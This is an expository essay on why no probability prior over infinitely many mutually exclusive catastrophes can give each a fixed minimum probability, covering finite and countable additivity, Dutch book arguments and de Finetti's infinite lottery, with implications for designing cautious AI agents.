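# Why no prior over infinitely many catastrophes can be cautious about all of them, and what follows for safety

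## A prior, a list of catastrophes and an agent that must decide

In statistics and the theory of rational belief, a prior is an assignment of probabilities to the different ways the world might be, made before seeing the evidence. Some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) hope to use priors to make machines careful, since an agent that gives a disaster some probability has a reason to avoid it even if nothing like it has ever happened. This approach has a problem when the list of possible disasters is infinite. The probabilities of mutually exclusive events cannot add up to more than 1, so some disasters on the list must have probabilities below any positive threshold we choose.

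Cohen and Hutter (2020) point out in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* that if designers could define the set of all bad outcomes, they could program an agent to avoid them, but nobody can write that definition for a complex enough environment. The agent can't complete the list by trial and error either, because some errors can't be undone. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses the word "catastrophe" for an error that no later good behaviour can repair. For example, a self-driving car can't make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. Designers could train an agent only in laboratories where every mistake is recoverable, but the paper argues that a sufficiently general agent will inevitably meet situations in the real world that are new to it. So the designer has to give the agent beliefs about dangers that neither of them has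 seen, and a rule for acting on those beliefs.

Other people have to judge whether a system is cautious enough. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, sets out how developers should do this. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, developers of the most advanced models who follow the code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation. They must then look for other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights, so the list is open-ended. They must also estimate how probable and how severe each risk is, and compare the estimates with limits they set beforehand. The code's wording, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires all this at least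 before they put a model on the market. The estimates are hard to make, since even developers often find it difficult to predict how their models will behave, according to the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, quoted in Computer Weekly.

### Hypotheses, priors and Bayes' rule

A hypothesis here is an account of how the world works that is complete enough to give a probability to every observation. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) call such accounts theories in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, which studies how an AI system could bound the risk of an action before taking it. They picture a committee whose members each hold a theory that fits the data so far. One member is right, but nobody knows which. Suppose nine members out of ten put the probability that some action causes harm at 0.1%, and the tenth puts it at 40%. The average is about 4%. If the tenth member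 is right, this average understates the danger by a factor of about ten, but does not miss it entirely.

The hypotheses that a reasoner considers make up its hypothesis class. They are rarely equally credible, so each needs a weight, and the weights before any data make up the prior. Cohen and Hutter build their agent this way. Each of its hypotheses is a world-model, which assigns a probability to each possible next observation and reward, given the agent's next action and everything it has done and observed so far. Every world-model gets a positive weight, and the weights sum to 1.

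Cohen and Hutter's class of world-models is countable, meaning that one could list its members as first, second, third and so on, possibly without end. The whole numbers are countable, and so are computer programs, because one can list them from shortest to longest. The possible biases of a coin are not countable, since a bias can be any number between 0 and 1 and no list contains all of those numbers. The restriction to countable classes is a minor limitation for an AI system. The world-models that a computer can, roughly speaking, approximate form a countable class, and Cohen and Hutter consider this class large enough that one can harmlessly assume it contains the true world.

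Evidence changes the weights through Bayes' rule. The reasoner multiplies the old weight of each hypothesis by the probability which that hypothesis gave to the observation, and then rescales the results so that they again sum to 1. In symbols, for a hypothesis H and evidence E:

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* uses the example of a coin that lands heads with probability either 0.4 or 0.6. Suppose each hypothesis starts with a weight of 0.5 and the coin lands heads. Multiplying each hypothesis's probability of heads by its weight gives 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Dividing both by their sum, 0.5, gives new weights of 0.4 and 0.6. These are the posterior, and they become the starting weights for the next toss. A second head would lower the first hypothesis's weight to about 0.31.

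A hypothesis with a prior probability of 0 stays at 0, because updating only multiplies that probability. An agent that gives a danger no prior probability can therefore never learn of it from evidence, and the risk bounds that Bengio and colleagues derive depend on the true theory having a nonzero prior weight. Evidence that two hypotheses predict equally well also leaves the ratio between their weights unchanged. If an agent has never run a certain procedure, two hypotheses about how it might go wrong may well predict everything the agent has seen so far equally well. The agent must then decide using the ratio set by its prior. The choice of prior matters much more for dangers too severe to observe even once than it does in ordinary statistics, where the data eventually outweigh it.

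### Sums of probabilities and expected utility

Andrei Kolmogorov gave the rules of probability their standard form in 1933. As given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), the rules are that no probability is negative, the probability that something or other happens is 1, and the probability that one of two mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities. The third rule, called finite additivity, extends by repetition to any finite number of mutually exclusive events. For example, a fair die lands on an even number with probability 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/2.

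Countable additivity extends the rule to an endless list. *Uniform Probability on Infinite Spaces Considered Harmful* (2009), a post on the blog Three-Toed Sloth, illustrates the finite rule with a process that produces a string of 0s and 1s. The probability that the first 1 has appeared by time 3 is the sum of the probabilities that it appears at times 1, 2 and 3. Finding the probability that a 1 ever appears means adding endlessly many terms, which requires countable additivity. An endless sum can have a finite total. For example, 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on gets as close to 1 as one likes without passing it. Kolmogorov adopted the stronger rule but conceded that the restriction was arbitrary, and philosophers still dispute whether rational belief has to obey it.

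Beliefs do not yet tell an agent what to do. The usual decision rule is to maximise expected utility, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) divides it into three components. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how good it is. A probability function gives each event a number for how likely it is. The third component is the instruction to multiply each utility by its probability, add up the results and prefer the action with the highest total:

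EU = p₁ × u₁ + p₂ × u₂ + p₃ × u₃ + ...

One of the entry's examples is a lottery with an even chance of paying $100, a 30% chance of paying $300 and a 20% chance of paying $200. If utility is measured in dollars, the lottery's expected utility is 50 + 90 + 40 = 180. The same reasoning applies to outcomes other than money. A cook who cracks one more egg into an omelette gets a larger omelette if the egg is fresh and a ruined one if it is rotten. If, compared with the small omelette, the larger one is 1 unit better and the ruined one is 20 units worse, the extra egg is worth cracking only when the probability that it is rotten is below 1 in 21. Many decisions about safety similarly weigh a modest, likely gain against a rare, much larger loss.

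The encyclopedia entry names four challenges to expected utility theory: infinite or unbounded values, goods that cannot be compared, imprecise probabilities and risk aversion. The first and third apply directly to an infinite list of catastrophes, because losses may grow without limit and the evidence may not single out one prior.

### A floor under every danger

Let C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on be a list of mutually exclusive catastrophes. A prior P is uniformly cautious about the list if there is a single number ε > 0 such that P(Cₙ) ≥ ε for every n.

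This demand is much stronger than what philosophers call regularity, which requires only that everything possible has some positive probability. Several authors have defended regularity as a form of open-mindedness. But a regular prior may assign a probability of one in a million to the first catastrophe, one in a trillion to the second, and ever smaller probabilities to the rest. An agent with such a prior rules nothing out, but in practice it may still ignore nearly everything on the list.

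If the list includes everything that could go wrong, uniform caution would also cover catastrophes the designers didn't foresee, because the same probability floor ε applies to every entry. Suppose ε is one in a million, and some action is certain to cause catastrophe n if catastrophe n is a real possibility in the agent's world. The action then has an expected loss of at least a millionth of the damage. An agent that maximises expected utility will refuse it for a gain of 1 whenever the damage exceeds a million, even if nobody knows beforehand what catastrophe n is.

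The floor would also limit how much evidence the agent needs before it takes a danger seriously. Under Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies the odds of one hypothesis against another by how many times more probable the first made that evidence. A catastrophe that starts at one in a million therefore reaches roughly even odds once the evidence favours it by a million to one. If the floor is one in a million, that much evidence is enough for every catastrophe on the list. A floor would also help anyone judging a claim of caution, because they would have one number to ask for and check.

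A prior over a finite list of catastrophes can give each one the same positive probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *God's Lottery* begins with a fair lottery of 90 tickets, each with a probability of 1/90. Similarly, someone who gives 90 catastrophes a total probability of 1% can give each of them 1 in 9,000. The entry then turns to a fair lottery on all the positive whole numbers, where this method fails because equal positive real probabilities, however small, would add up to more than 1.

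### A procedure with endlessly many possible failures

A small example lets us compare priors and decision rules by the choices they lead to. An agent can run a procedure for a gain of 1 or decline and get 0. The procedure contains at most one hidden failure from an infinite list, numbered n = 1, 2, 3, and so on. If it contains one, running it also causes a loss of 50, for a net payoff of −49. The agent's prior gives failure n a probability of 0.01 × 2⁻ⁿ, so each failure is half as probable as the one before it.

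| Failure | Probability | Share of the expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.0025 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.00125 | 0.0625 |
| 4 | 0.000625 | 0.03125 |
| All later ones together | 0.000625 | 0.03125 |
| Total | 0.01 | 0.5 |

With probability 0.99 there is no failure. The expected payoff of running the procedure is 1 − 50 × 0.01 = 0.5, which is more than 0, so the agent runs it.

Failure 1 alone accounts for half of the expected loss. The failures after the tenth have a combined probability of about one in 100,000 and contribute less than 0.0005 to the expected loss, so an agent that had never considered them would reach the same decision. The prior is regular with respect to the failures, since each has a positive probability, but it is not uniformly cautious. Failure 13 is slightly more probable than one in a million, failure 14 is less probable than that, and the probabilities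 keep halving. This seems harmless as long as every failure carries a loss of 50. The agent would decline if the total probability of failure were above 0.02, or if the loss from each failure were above 100, and neither threshold depends on how the probability is spread along the list.

Testing can help, within limits. Suppose engineers rule out failure 1 and learn nothing about the others. Bayes' rule removes the 0.005 assigned to failure 1 and rescales the rest, so the total probability of failure becomes about 0.00503 and the expected payoff rises to about 0.75. Failure 2 remains exactly twice as probable as failure 3.

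Anyone who sets or judges the prior and decision rule for such an agent faces several choices. They can keep countable additivity, or give it up in the hope of treating an endless list more evenly. They must divide the probability among the failures, for example by halving it at each step. They must decide how to treat losses that grow along the list, and whether the agent may ignore probabilities below some threshold. They can replace expected utility with a precautionary rule, or the single prior with a set of priors. For an AI system, they must also decide how many hypotheses it should consider and work out what safety guarantees they can then expect.

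## What no prior can do, and what it still can

In the running example, every failure from the fourteenth on has a probability below one in a million. A designer who finds that too low can choose a prior that keeps many more failures above that threshold, but no prior can keep all of them above it. Two separate results explain why. Result A limits how many mutually exclusive catastrophes can each reach a given probability, and result B limits the total probability of the failures far down the list. Result A needs only finite additivity, which all theorists accept, as Easwaran notes in *Why Countable Additivity?*. Result B needs countable additivity, so someone who rejects that axiom can reject result B but must still accept result A.

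### At most 1/ε catastrophes can reach ε

Result A: for any ε > 0, at most 1/ε mutually exclusive catastrophes can have a probability of ε or more.

Suppose that m mutually exclusive catastrophes each have a probability of at least ε. By finite additivity, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities, which is at least m × ε. No probability exceeds 1, so m × ε ≤ 1, and m is at most 1/ε.

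No prior can be uniformly cautious about an infinite list of mutually exclusive catastrophes, in the sense of giving each one a probability of at least some fixed ε > 0. At most 1/ε mutually exclusive events can have a probability of ε or more, so all but finitely many catastrophes on the list must fall below ε. Hájek (2003) uses this old argument in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, noting that at most two disjoint events can have a probability of 1/2 or more, at most three can have 1/3 or more, and so on.

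The cap is lower if catastrophe as a whole is unlikely. If the probability that some catastrophe happens is q, the same proof shows that at most q/ε catastrophes can have probability ε or more. In the running example q is 0.01, so any prior with that total can give at most 10,000 catastrophes a probability of one in a million or more, and the halving prior does so for 13.

The proof also applies to long finite lists. Suppose a machine has 20 on/off switches, and each of the 1,048,576 ways to set them corresponds to a different possible failure. At least 48,576 of these failures must then have probabilities below one in a million, even if the machine is certain to fail.

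### The far end of the list adds up to almost nothing

Result B is that for any ε > 0 there is a number N such that the catastrophes after the Nth, taken together, have a probability below ε.

If pₙ is the probability of catastrophe n, and S is the probability that some catastrophe on the list happens, then S = p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + ... by countable additivity. The running totals p₁ + ... + p_N therefore approach S as N grows, and the probability of the tail after N, which is S − (p₁ + ... + p_N), approaches 0. We can then choose the first N for which the tail's probability is below ε.

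A second proof uses continuity from above. If each event in a sequence contains the next, their probabilities approach the probability that all of them happen. *From Continuity of Probability to Distribution Functions*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Illinois, derives this from countable additivity. The event "a catastrophe numbered above N happens" shrinks as N grows. No world belongs to all these events, since a world with catastrophe 7 drops out once N reaches 7, so their probabilities approach 0.

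Result A implies that the catastrophes far enough down the list are individually improbable. Result B adds that they are improbable even taken together, which can fail without countable additivity. It fails in the earlier example of a fair lottery on all the positive whole numbers, which is possible if probabilities need only be finitely additive. As *Uniform Distributions on the Natural Numbers* notes, every finite set of tickets in this lottery has probability 0, and every set that leaves out only finitely many tickets has probability 1. If catastrophes had these probabilities, result A would hold, because no single catastrophe would reach any positive ε. But for every N, the catastrophes after N would together have probability 1.

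Bruno de Finetti, who defended this lottery, complained that countable additivity compels us to assign "practically the entire probability to some finite set of events" (quoted in Bartha 2004, *Countable Additivity and the de Finetti Lottery*). Bartha also reports the philosopher Kevin Kelly's version of this complaint, which concerns universal claims, such as the claim that a procedure will never fail however often people run it. Let catastrophe n be a first failure on run n. A reasoner who obeys countable additivity must then be nearly certain that the first failure, if there is one, will come within some fixed number of runs, even though infinitely many runs lie beyond that point.

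This bias affects how much testing can reassure an engineer. If the engineer gives a first failure on run n the probability 0.01 × 2⁻ⁿ, the probability that the procedure ever fails starts at 1%. After ten successful runs, it falls to about 1 in 100,000. If the engineer starts with 0.01/(n(n+1)) instead, which also adds up to 1%, the same ten runs leave a probability of about 1 in 1,100. The difference comes entirely from how the two priors spread that 1% over the runs before any were made.

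### Counting what clears one in a million

Result B gives no general value for N. However large N is, some prior puts nearly all its probability on hypotheses beyond the Nth. Three simple priors show how much the numbers can vary when the floor ε is one in a million. Each spreads a total probability of 1 over a list of mutually exclusive hypotheses.

| Prior | Hypotheses at or above the floor | Combined probability of the rest | Smallest N with a tail below the floor |
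|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁻ⁿ | 19 | about 0.000002 | 20 |
| 1/(n(n+1)) | 999 | 0.001 | 1,000,000 |
| Uniform on the first million | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |

Under the first prior, hypothesis 19 has a probability of about 1.9 in a million, and hypothesis 20 has a probability of just under one in a million. Almost as soon as the individual probabilities drop below the floor, the total probability of the tail does too.

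Under the second prior, hypothesis 999 has a probability of 1 in 999,000, just above the floor of one in a million, and hypothesis 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 1,001,000, just below it. Since 1/(n(n+1)) equals 1/n − 1/(n+1), neighbouring terms cancel when we add them up, and the hypotheses after N have a total probability of exactly 1/(N+1). The hypotheses below the floor therefore have a combined probability of one in a thousand, which is a thousand times the floor. A reviewer who discarded every hypothesis below the floor would discard very little probability under the first prior and considerably more under the second.

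The uniform prior reaches the cap of result A exactly, but it gives hypothesis 1,000,001 and everything after it probability 0, which no evidence can raise. Giving any of them a probability above 0 means taking some from the first million, and at least one of those then falls below the floor. The counts do not show which of the three priors is the most reasonable.

### When catastrophes can happen together

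Both results assume that at most one catastrophe on the list happens. In *Is this point novel?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objects to a version of result B by giving the example of an endless series of coin flips, each with probability 1/2 of landing heads. The reply is that the hypotheses exclude one another, since each describes all the data we will ever get. That answers the objection for hypotheses, but catastrophes can overlap, since a factory may suffer both a fire and a flood.

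Suppose first that no possible world contains more than k of the catastrophes. Take m catastrophes that each have a probability of at least ε, and count how many of them happen. The average of this count equals the sum of their probabilities, which is at least m × ε. The average is also at most k, because the count never exceeds k. Hence m × ε ≤ k, so at most k/ε catastrophes can have a probability of at least ε. For example, if ε is one in a million, the limit is one million catastrophes when a world can contain only one, and three million when it can contain up to three.

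The bound holds without a fixed limit k, as long as the expected number of catastrophes is finite. Sigman (2009), in *Borel-Cantelli Lemmas*, uses the same identity for infinite lists, where the expected number of events that happen is the sum of their probabilities. If a reasoner expects five catastrophes on average, at most 5/ε of them can have probability ε or more, even if some worlds contain far more than five. Sigman also shows that when the expected number is finite, only finitely many events happen, with probability 1.

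So if a prior gives each of infinitely many catastrophes a probability of at least some ε > 0, the expected number that happen is infinite. The probability that infinitely many of them happen is also at least ε.

For the proof, let Gₙ be the event that at least one of catastrophes n, n+1, n+2 and so on happens. Gₙ includes catastrophe n, so its probability is at least ε. All the Gₙ occur exactly when every point on the list has a catastrophe at or after it that happens, which means that infinitely many happen. Since each Gₙ contains the next, continuity from above makes the probability of this the limit of the probabilities of the Gₙ, which is at least ε because each of them is.

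This is a case of the reverse Fatou inequality, which *More about events*, a mathematics workshop sheet, sets as an exercise for arbitrary sequences of events. The general inequality is about averages of functions, and ProofWiki's *Reverse Fatou's Lemma/Positive Measurable Functions* requires that some function with a finite average lie above all of them. Events always meet this condition, because the function that equals 1 when an event happens and 0 when it doesn't is never greater than 1. Losses that grow without limit may not meet it.

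The probability of infinitely many catastrophes can be as low as ε or as high as 1, depending on how the catastrophes are related. If a single cause of probability ε triggers all of them, infinitely many happen with probability ε. If they are independent, infinitely many happen with probability 1, however small ε is. For the cases in between, the Illinois notes give the Kochen–Stone lemma, a bound that compares the probabilities of single events with those of pairs. The bound is exact in both extreme cases, giving ε for a single common cause and 1 for independent events.

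The overlap also has to be widespread. Bergelson (1985) proved in *Sets of recurrence of Zm-actions and properties of sets of differences* that any infinite collection of events with the same positive probability contains an infinite subset in which any finite number of events have a positive probability of happening together. The Lean community's *Bergelson's intersectivity lemma* is a computer-checked version for events whose probabilities are at least some fixed positive number. A reasoner who gives each of infinitely many catastrophes at least some fixed positive probability must therefore also give some positive probability to a thousand of them happening together, to a million happening together, and so on.

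This commitment can be small. Suppose an agent faces an endless list of procedures, each with a gain of 1 and a loss of 50 if it is faulty. The agent gives a probability of 0.03 to the hypothesis that the whole batch is faulty, and thinks that otherwise every procedure is sound. Each procedure then has an expected payoff of 1 − 50 × 0.03 = −0.5, so the agent declines them all. One hypothesis has made it cautious about infinitely many dangers, and result A does not apply because the dangers overlap. But if a faulty procedure always fails, one successful run of any procedure refutes the hypothesis, and the agent loses its caution about all the others.

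If each catastrophe would permanently destroy the agent, and no two strike at the same instant, the events "catastrophe n comes first" are mutually exclusive. Results A and B then apply fully to these events, even if the underlying dangers overlap.

### Small probabilities with a large total

Neither result limits the probability that at least one catastrophe happens. If failure n has probability 0.99 × 2⁻ⁿ, the procedure fails with probability 0.99, yet all but the first 19 failures are below one in a million. A more extreme prior puts every failure below the one-in-a-million floor by giving each of 99 million exclusive failures a probability of one in 100 million, and the total is again 0.99. In the running example, an agent with either prior would expect a payoff of 1 − 50 × 0.99 = −48.5 from running the procedure, so it would decline.

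Someone judging a safety claim therefore learns little from an assurance that no single failure is more probable than one in a million. They need the total probability of failure, or at least a bound on it. Engineers estimate such totals for nuclear power plants. *Cut Set Analysis* (Weglian, 2026), a tutorial from the Electric Power Research Institute, describes how they list "cut sets", the smallest combinations of component failures that cause the accident under study, and estimate the accident's overall probability from the list. In one example the total is 1.01%. Setting one component's failure probability to 0 lowers the total to 0.0103%, so that component contributes to about 99% of the risk.

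For complicated systems the engineers cannot generate every cut set, so they have to truncate the list. The omitted combinations make the estimate too low. But cut sets can share components and occur together, so adding up their probabilities counts some accidents twice, which makes the estimate too high. According to Weglian, nobody can determine at what point in the list the estimate passes the true value. Result B gives some support for truncating a list of exclusive failures, since the probability of the omitted part must eventually become negligible, but it does not establish how long the list has to be before that happens.

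### No particular catastrophe has to be improbable

Every prior over an infinite list of mutually exclusive catastrophes gives some of them a low probability, but no particular catastrophe has to be among them. A designer worried about failure 1,000,000 can give it a probability of 0.9 and divide the remaining 0.1 among the others. Results A and B still hold, with the low probabilities falling on other failures.

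The numbering of the list is a choice. A comment on *Against Occam's Razor*, another LessWrong post, derives result B for any prior over a countable class of hypotheses, however they are numbered. If they are numbered by complexity, the sufficiently complex ones must together have little probability, and the same is true of hypotheses far along in an order based on some other feature. Renumbering can change N by a lot. If the designer in the running example swaps the labels of failure 1 and failure 1,000,000, the smallest N with a tail below one in a million jumps from 14 to 1,000,000, though every failure is as probable as before.

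One reply to that comment calls the point "a bit of a technicality", because people could write down only finitely many hypotheses in the lifetime of the universe, and a prior over those can favour complex ones as strongly as one likes. This is a fair objection to reading result B as a defence of simplicity. It is a weaker objection to result A, which already limits lists short enough to store on a computer, as the machine with 20 switches shows.

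### Dangers that form a continuum

A reactor might fail at one exact temperature, which could be any number in some range. The class of possible failures is then uncountable, so no list can contain them all. Hájek extends result A to such classes by grouping the possibilities into those with probability 1, those with 1/2 or more, those with 1/3 or more, and so on. Every positive probability is larger than 1/n for some n, so every possibility with a positive probability is in one of these groups. By result A each group is finite, so we can list all their members by going through the groups in turn. At most countably many possibilities therefore have a positive probability, as *Uncountable sample spaces are way too large* (TsviBT, 2016) also states. All the others have probability 0 or none at all.

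So no single real-valued prior can even be regular over an uncountable class. In practice, people assign probabilities to ranges instead of exact points. A uniform prior over an interval gives each millionth of it a probability of one in a million, and result A applies to such ranges just as it does to a list.

### From improbable to neglected

Whether an agent must neglect most of an infinite list of catastrophes depends on how it makes decisions as well as on its prior. A commenter on *Against Occam's Razor* separates the probability one gives a model from the decision to use it, and notes that people use Newtonian gravity although they know it is wrong. The same distinction applies to dangers. The EU's AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*), so a low probability alone does not make a risk small.

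Here, an agent neglects a catastrophe if removing it from the prior would not change the agent's choice. Failure 20 in the running example has a probability of about one in 100 million. With a loss of 50, it contributes less than a millionth of a unit to the expected loss, so an agent that maximises expected utility neglects it. If the loss from failure 20 alone rises to a billion, it contributes about 9.5, far more than the gain of 1, so the agent declines even though the failure's probability has not changed. An agent that ignores every probability below one in a million would run the procedure in both cases. An agent that looks only at the worst possible outcome would decline in both, and would still decline if failure 20 were a trillion times less probable.

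For an agent that maximises expected utility, result B justifies neglecting a tail when losses have a ceiling L. A tail with probability δ then contributes at most δ × L to the expected loss, so leaving it out can change the choice only if the options' expected payoffs differ by less than that. Suppose the total probability of failure is 0.021, still halving along the list, and each failure again means a loss of 50. Running the procedure has an expected payoff of −0.05, so the agent declines. If it left out every failure after the fourth, it would calculate a payoff of about +0.016 and run the procedure. If it left out only those after the fifth, it would still decline. Without a ceiling on losses, this bound doesn't exist, and even a very improbable tail can change the choice.

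## Whether giving up countable additivity helps

A designer who dislikes result B, which leaves almost no probability for the far end of the list, can give up countable additivity and require only finite additivity. Bruno de Finetti, who helped found the theory that probabilities are degrees of belief, argued that rationality permits this.

### A fair lottery over all the whole numbers

De Finetti's main example is the fair lottery on all the positive whole numbers, in which every ticket has probability 0 and yet one is certain to win. Howson (2024) reconstructs the argument in *Beyond finite additivity*. A reasoner may spread probability evenly over the tickets of a finite lottery or over a bounded interval of real numbers, so it would be odd if they could not do so over a countable list, which is larger than the first and smaller than the second. Countable additivity forbids this, and de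 Finetti thought that a purely formal rule should not. He accepted countable additivity where it suited a problem, but would not impose it in every case. According to Howson (2008), in *De Finetti, countable additivity, consistency and coherence*, de Finetti often described the constraints of consistency as logical, and countable additivity seemed to him to go beyond them.

It is doubtful whether anyone could hold a fair infinite lottery. Norton (2019), in *How NOT to Build an Infinite Lottery Machine*, considers a pointer that spins on a dial and draws a ticket if it stops at a rational fraction of a full turn. There are countably many such fractions and the pointer is equally likely to stop at each, but the probability that it stops at a rational fraction at all is 0. Attaching a set of irrational angles to each fraction would make the machine always produce a result, but nobody knows how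 to define suitable sets explicitly, so nobody could tell which ticket had won. Norton argues that every design using ordinary randomisers fails in this way, and that switching to finite additivity does not help, because the sets would still be impossible to specify. Bartha answers an older version of this objection by separating belief from mechanism. Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random, one landing heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. We should give heads a probability of 0.5, although we know that neither coin is fair. Similarly, spreading probability evenly over catastrophes could express ignorance about their source.

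### How an even spread changes the agent's choices

Suppose the agent in the running example keeps the total probability of failure at 0.01 but spreads it evenly across the failures. Each failure then has probability 0, and the failures after the Nth together have probability 0.01, however large N is. The expected payoff of running the procedure is still 0.5, so the agent still runs it.

The even spread makes a difference once engineers start testing. If the total probability of failure is raised to 0.03, running the procedure has an expected payoff of −0.5. An agent with the halving prior declines at first, but if engineers rule out failure 1, its total probability of failure drops to about 0.015 and it runs the procedure. An agent with the even prior still gives failure a probability of 0.03 after engineers have ruled out the first million failures, and no finite number of such tests will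 lead it to run the procedure. This is the caution about distant failures that result B forbids, and it has attracted people who work on rare disasters. For example, the economist Graciela Chichilnisky's criterion for ranking actions includes a similar concern for the tail.

The even prior does not restore uniform caution, because it gives each failure a probability of 0, which is below every positive ε. Suppose another procedure risks only failure 7, which would now cause a loss of a billion. An agent with the even prior calculates an expected loss of 0 and runs the procedure for a gain of 1. The halving prior, even with a total probability of only 0.01, gives an expected loss of about 78,000.

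If the losses differ from one failure to the next, the agent also needs probabilities for infinite sets of failures, and these do not follow from the zeros. A natural choice is asymptotic density, which *Fair Infinite Lotteries* (Wenmackers and Horsten, 2010) describes. It is the limit, as n grows, of the share of the first n tickets that belong to the set. The even numbers get 1/2, and the multiples of four get 1/4. Some sets have no such limit, but mathematicians can extend density to a finitely additive measure on all sets.

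These densities depend on the numbering. Suppose the total probability is 0.03 and only failures 1, 5, 9 and so on do any damage, each costing 100. They have a quarter of the total, so the expected loss is 0.75 and the agent runs the procedure. If the failures are renumbered so that the harmful ones take all the odd numbers and the harmless ones all the even numbers, the harmful ones have half of the total, the expected loss is 1.5, and the agent declines. Bartha, who discusses a paradox of this kind, concludes that an even distribution over a countable set depends on a particular ordering of its members. That may be acceptable for lottery tickets, which have numbers printed on them, but catastrophes have no such numbers, so an even distribution over them is less neutral than it looks.

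### A sure loss from infinitely many bets

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent finds acceptable individually but that together lose it money whatever happens. The table gives a Dutch book against the agent that spreads a total probability of 0.01 evenly over the failures. The agent sells one bet on "no failure" and one on each failure, and must pay 1 on any bet whose event happens.

| Event on which the agent must pay 1 | Fair price | Price with a bonus |
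|---|---|---|
| No failure | 0.99 | 0.99333 |
| Failure 1 | 0 | 0.00111 |
| Failure 2 | 0 | 0.00037 |
| Each later failure (prices added together) | 0 | 0.00019 |
| Total received | 0.99 | 0.995 |

Exactly one of these events happens, so the agent always pays out 1. It received only 0.99 for the bets at its own fair prices, so it is certain to lose 0.01. With the halving prior, the bets on the failures would have brought in another 0.01, and the agent would have broken even.

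In 1999 Jon Williamson gave a version of this argument in which only a finite amount of money may change hands when the agent buys and sells the bets. As Easwaran points out, Williamson's argument proves more than countable additivity, because it doesn't require the list of bets to be countable. It would also rule out a uniform distribution over an interval, which almost everyone accepts even though it gives every single point probability 0.

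Brian Skyrms found a way to limit the argument to countable lists. An agent that sells a bet on failure 1 for nothing can lose but cannot gain, so it may reasonably refuse. If it insists on a small bonus for every bet, the bookmaker can make each bonus a third of the one before, as in the last column, so that the bonuses add up to only 0.005. The agent then willingly accepts every bet and still loses 0.005. The method doesn't work for an uncountable list, because uncountably many positive bonuses add up to infinity.

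De Finetti knew about the Dutch book and did not think it decisive. If the agent sold only the bets on "no failure" and the first million failures, it would gain 0.99 whenever a later failure occurred. De Finetti required only that no finite set of bets guarantee a loss, and no finite part of the book does. The Dutch book argument also assumes that bets which are fair separately are fair together. He accepted this as an approximation for a few small bets, but thought applying it to infinitely many begged the question.

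Vann McGee strengthened this defence by constructing a set of bets that guarantees a loss for an agent that obeys countable additivity. Someone tosses a fair coin repeatedly. Bet 1 loses 1 if the first toss is heads and wins 3 if it is tails. Bet 2 loses 4 if the first toss is tails, and wins 12 if the first tails comes on the second toss. Bet 3 loses 12 if the first tails comes on the second toss, and wins 32 if it comes on the third. Later bets follow the same pattern. Every bet has an expected gain of 1, but together they lose exactly 1 however the coin lands. If the first tails comes on the second toss, for example, the agent loses 1 on bet 1, wins 12 on bet 2 and loses 12 on bet 3. Richard Pettigrew argues that if even this agent can be exploited with infinitely many bets, being open to this kind of exploitation is no sign of irrationality.

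Lopez-Wild (2026), in *Countable Dutch Book Arguments*, replies that McGee's stakes grow without limit. He uses a theorem from the statistician David Freedman's lecture notes, which allows infinite sets of bets only if their running total stays within some fixed bound. Under that restriction, an agent faces a Dutch book if and only if it violates countable additivity. The running total in the book against the even spread stays between −1 and 1, so McGee's example does not defend the even spread against that book.

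A follower of de Finetti can still refuse to add up infinitely many bets, whatever their size. But an agent that runs the procedure in the running example accepts something like an infinite set of bets, since it will lose 50 under each of infinitely many conditions. With the even prior, the expected loss is 0 for each condition alone and 0.5 for all of them together. The agent has to decide whether to run the procedure as a whole, so it must consider how these losses combine.

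Bartha tries to keep both the equal treatment of tickets and the Dutch book argument. On his view, a ticket in the infinite lottery has no fair price. Any positive price is too high, and 0 is too low because a free bet might pay off. The agent can still have a relative betting quotient, which sets the terms for trading a bet on one ticket for a bet on another. The quotient is 1 for any two tickets, so the agent will swap them one for one. The tickets have no probabilities, so countable additivity doesn't apply to them. This account of equal treatment is consistent, but an agent that maximises expected utility needs a probability for failure 7 to decide how much to spend on preventing it, and Bartha's account doesn't provide one.

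Bartha also does not think that his defence of equal tickets carries over to a procedure that might first fail on any run. Unlike lottery tickets, the hypotheses about when it first fails are not interchangeable, because a first failure on run 1,000 implies 999 successful runs before it and a first failure on run 1 implies none. Treating them as equally likely would also prevent any finite number of successful runs from supporting the claim that the procedure never fails.

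Easwaran's second argument does not involve betting. He compares the fair lottery with one that gives ticket n a probability of 2⁻ⁿ. Every ticket is more likely to win in the second lottery, so every ticket-holder in the fair lottery would want to switch, although each lottery has exactly one winner. He considers this absurd and concludes that the fair lottery's distribution is not a genuine probability. The comparison is stranger still for catastrophes, because the halving prior with a total of 0.01 gives every single failure a higher probability than an even prior with a total of 0.99 does. De Finetti's defenders can reply that the comparison assumes that the probabilities of single failures determine how probable failure is as a whole, which they deny.

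### Dubins's example

The mathematician Lester Dubins told de Finetti about a different difficulty. A screen is about to show a whole number, 0 or higher. Under hypothesis A, the number comes from a fair infinite lottery. Under hypothesis B, number n has probability 2^-(n+1), so 0 has probability 1/2, 1 has probability 1/4, and so on. Each hypothesis has a prior probability of 1/2.

Suppose the screen shows 3. Hypothesis B gave this a probability of 1/16 and hypothesis A gave it 0, so by Bayes' rule:

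P(B given 3) = (1/16 × 1/2) / (1/16 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2) = 1

Any other number leads to the same result, even one with a thousand digits, which is extremely improbable under B. The reasoner therefore knows beforehand that it will become certain of B, yet it gives B a probability of only 1/2.

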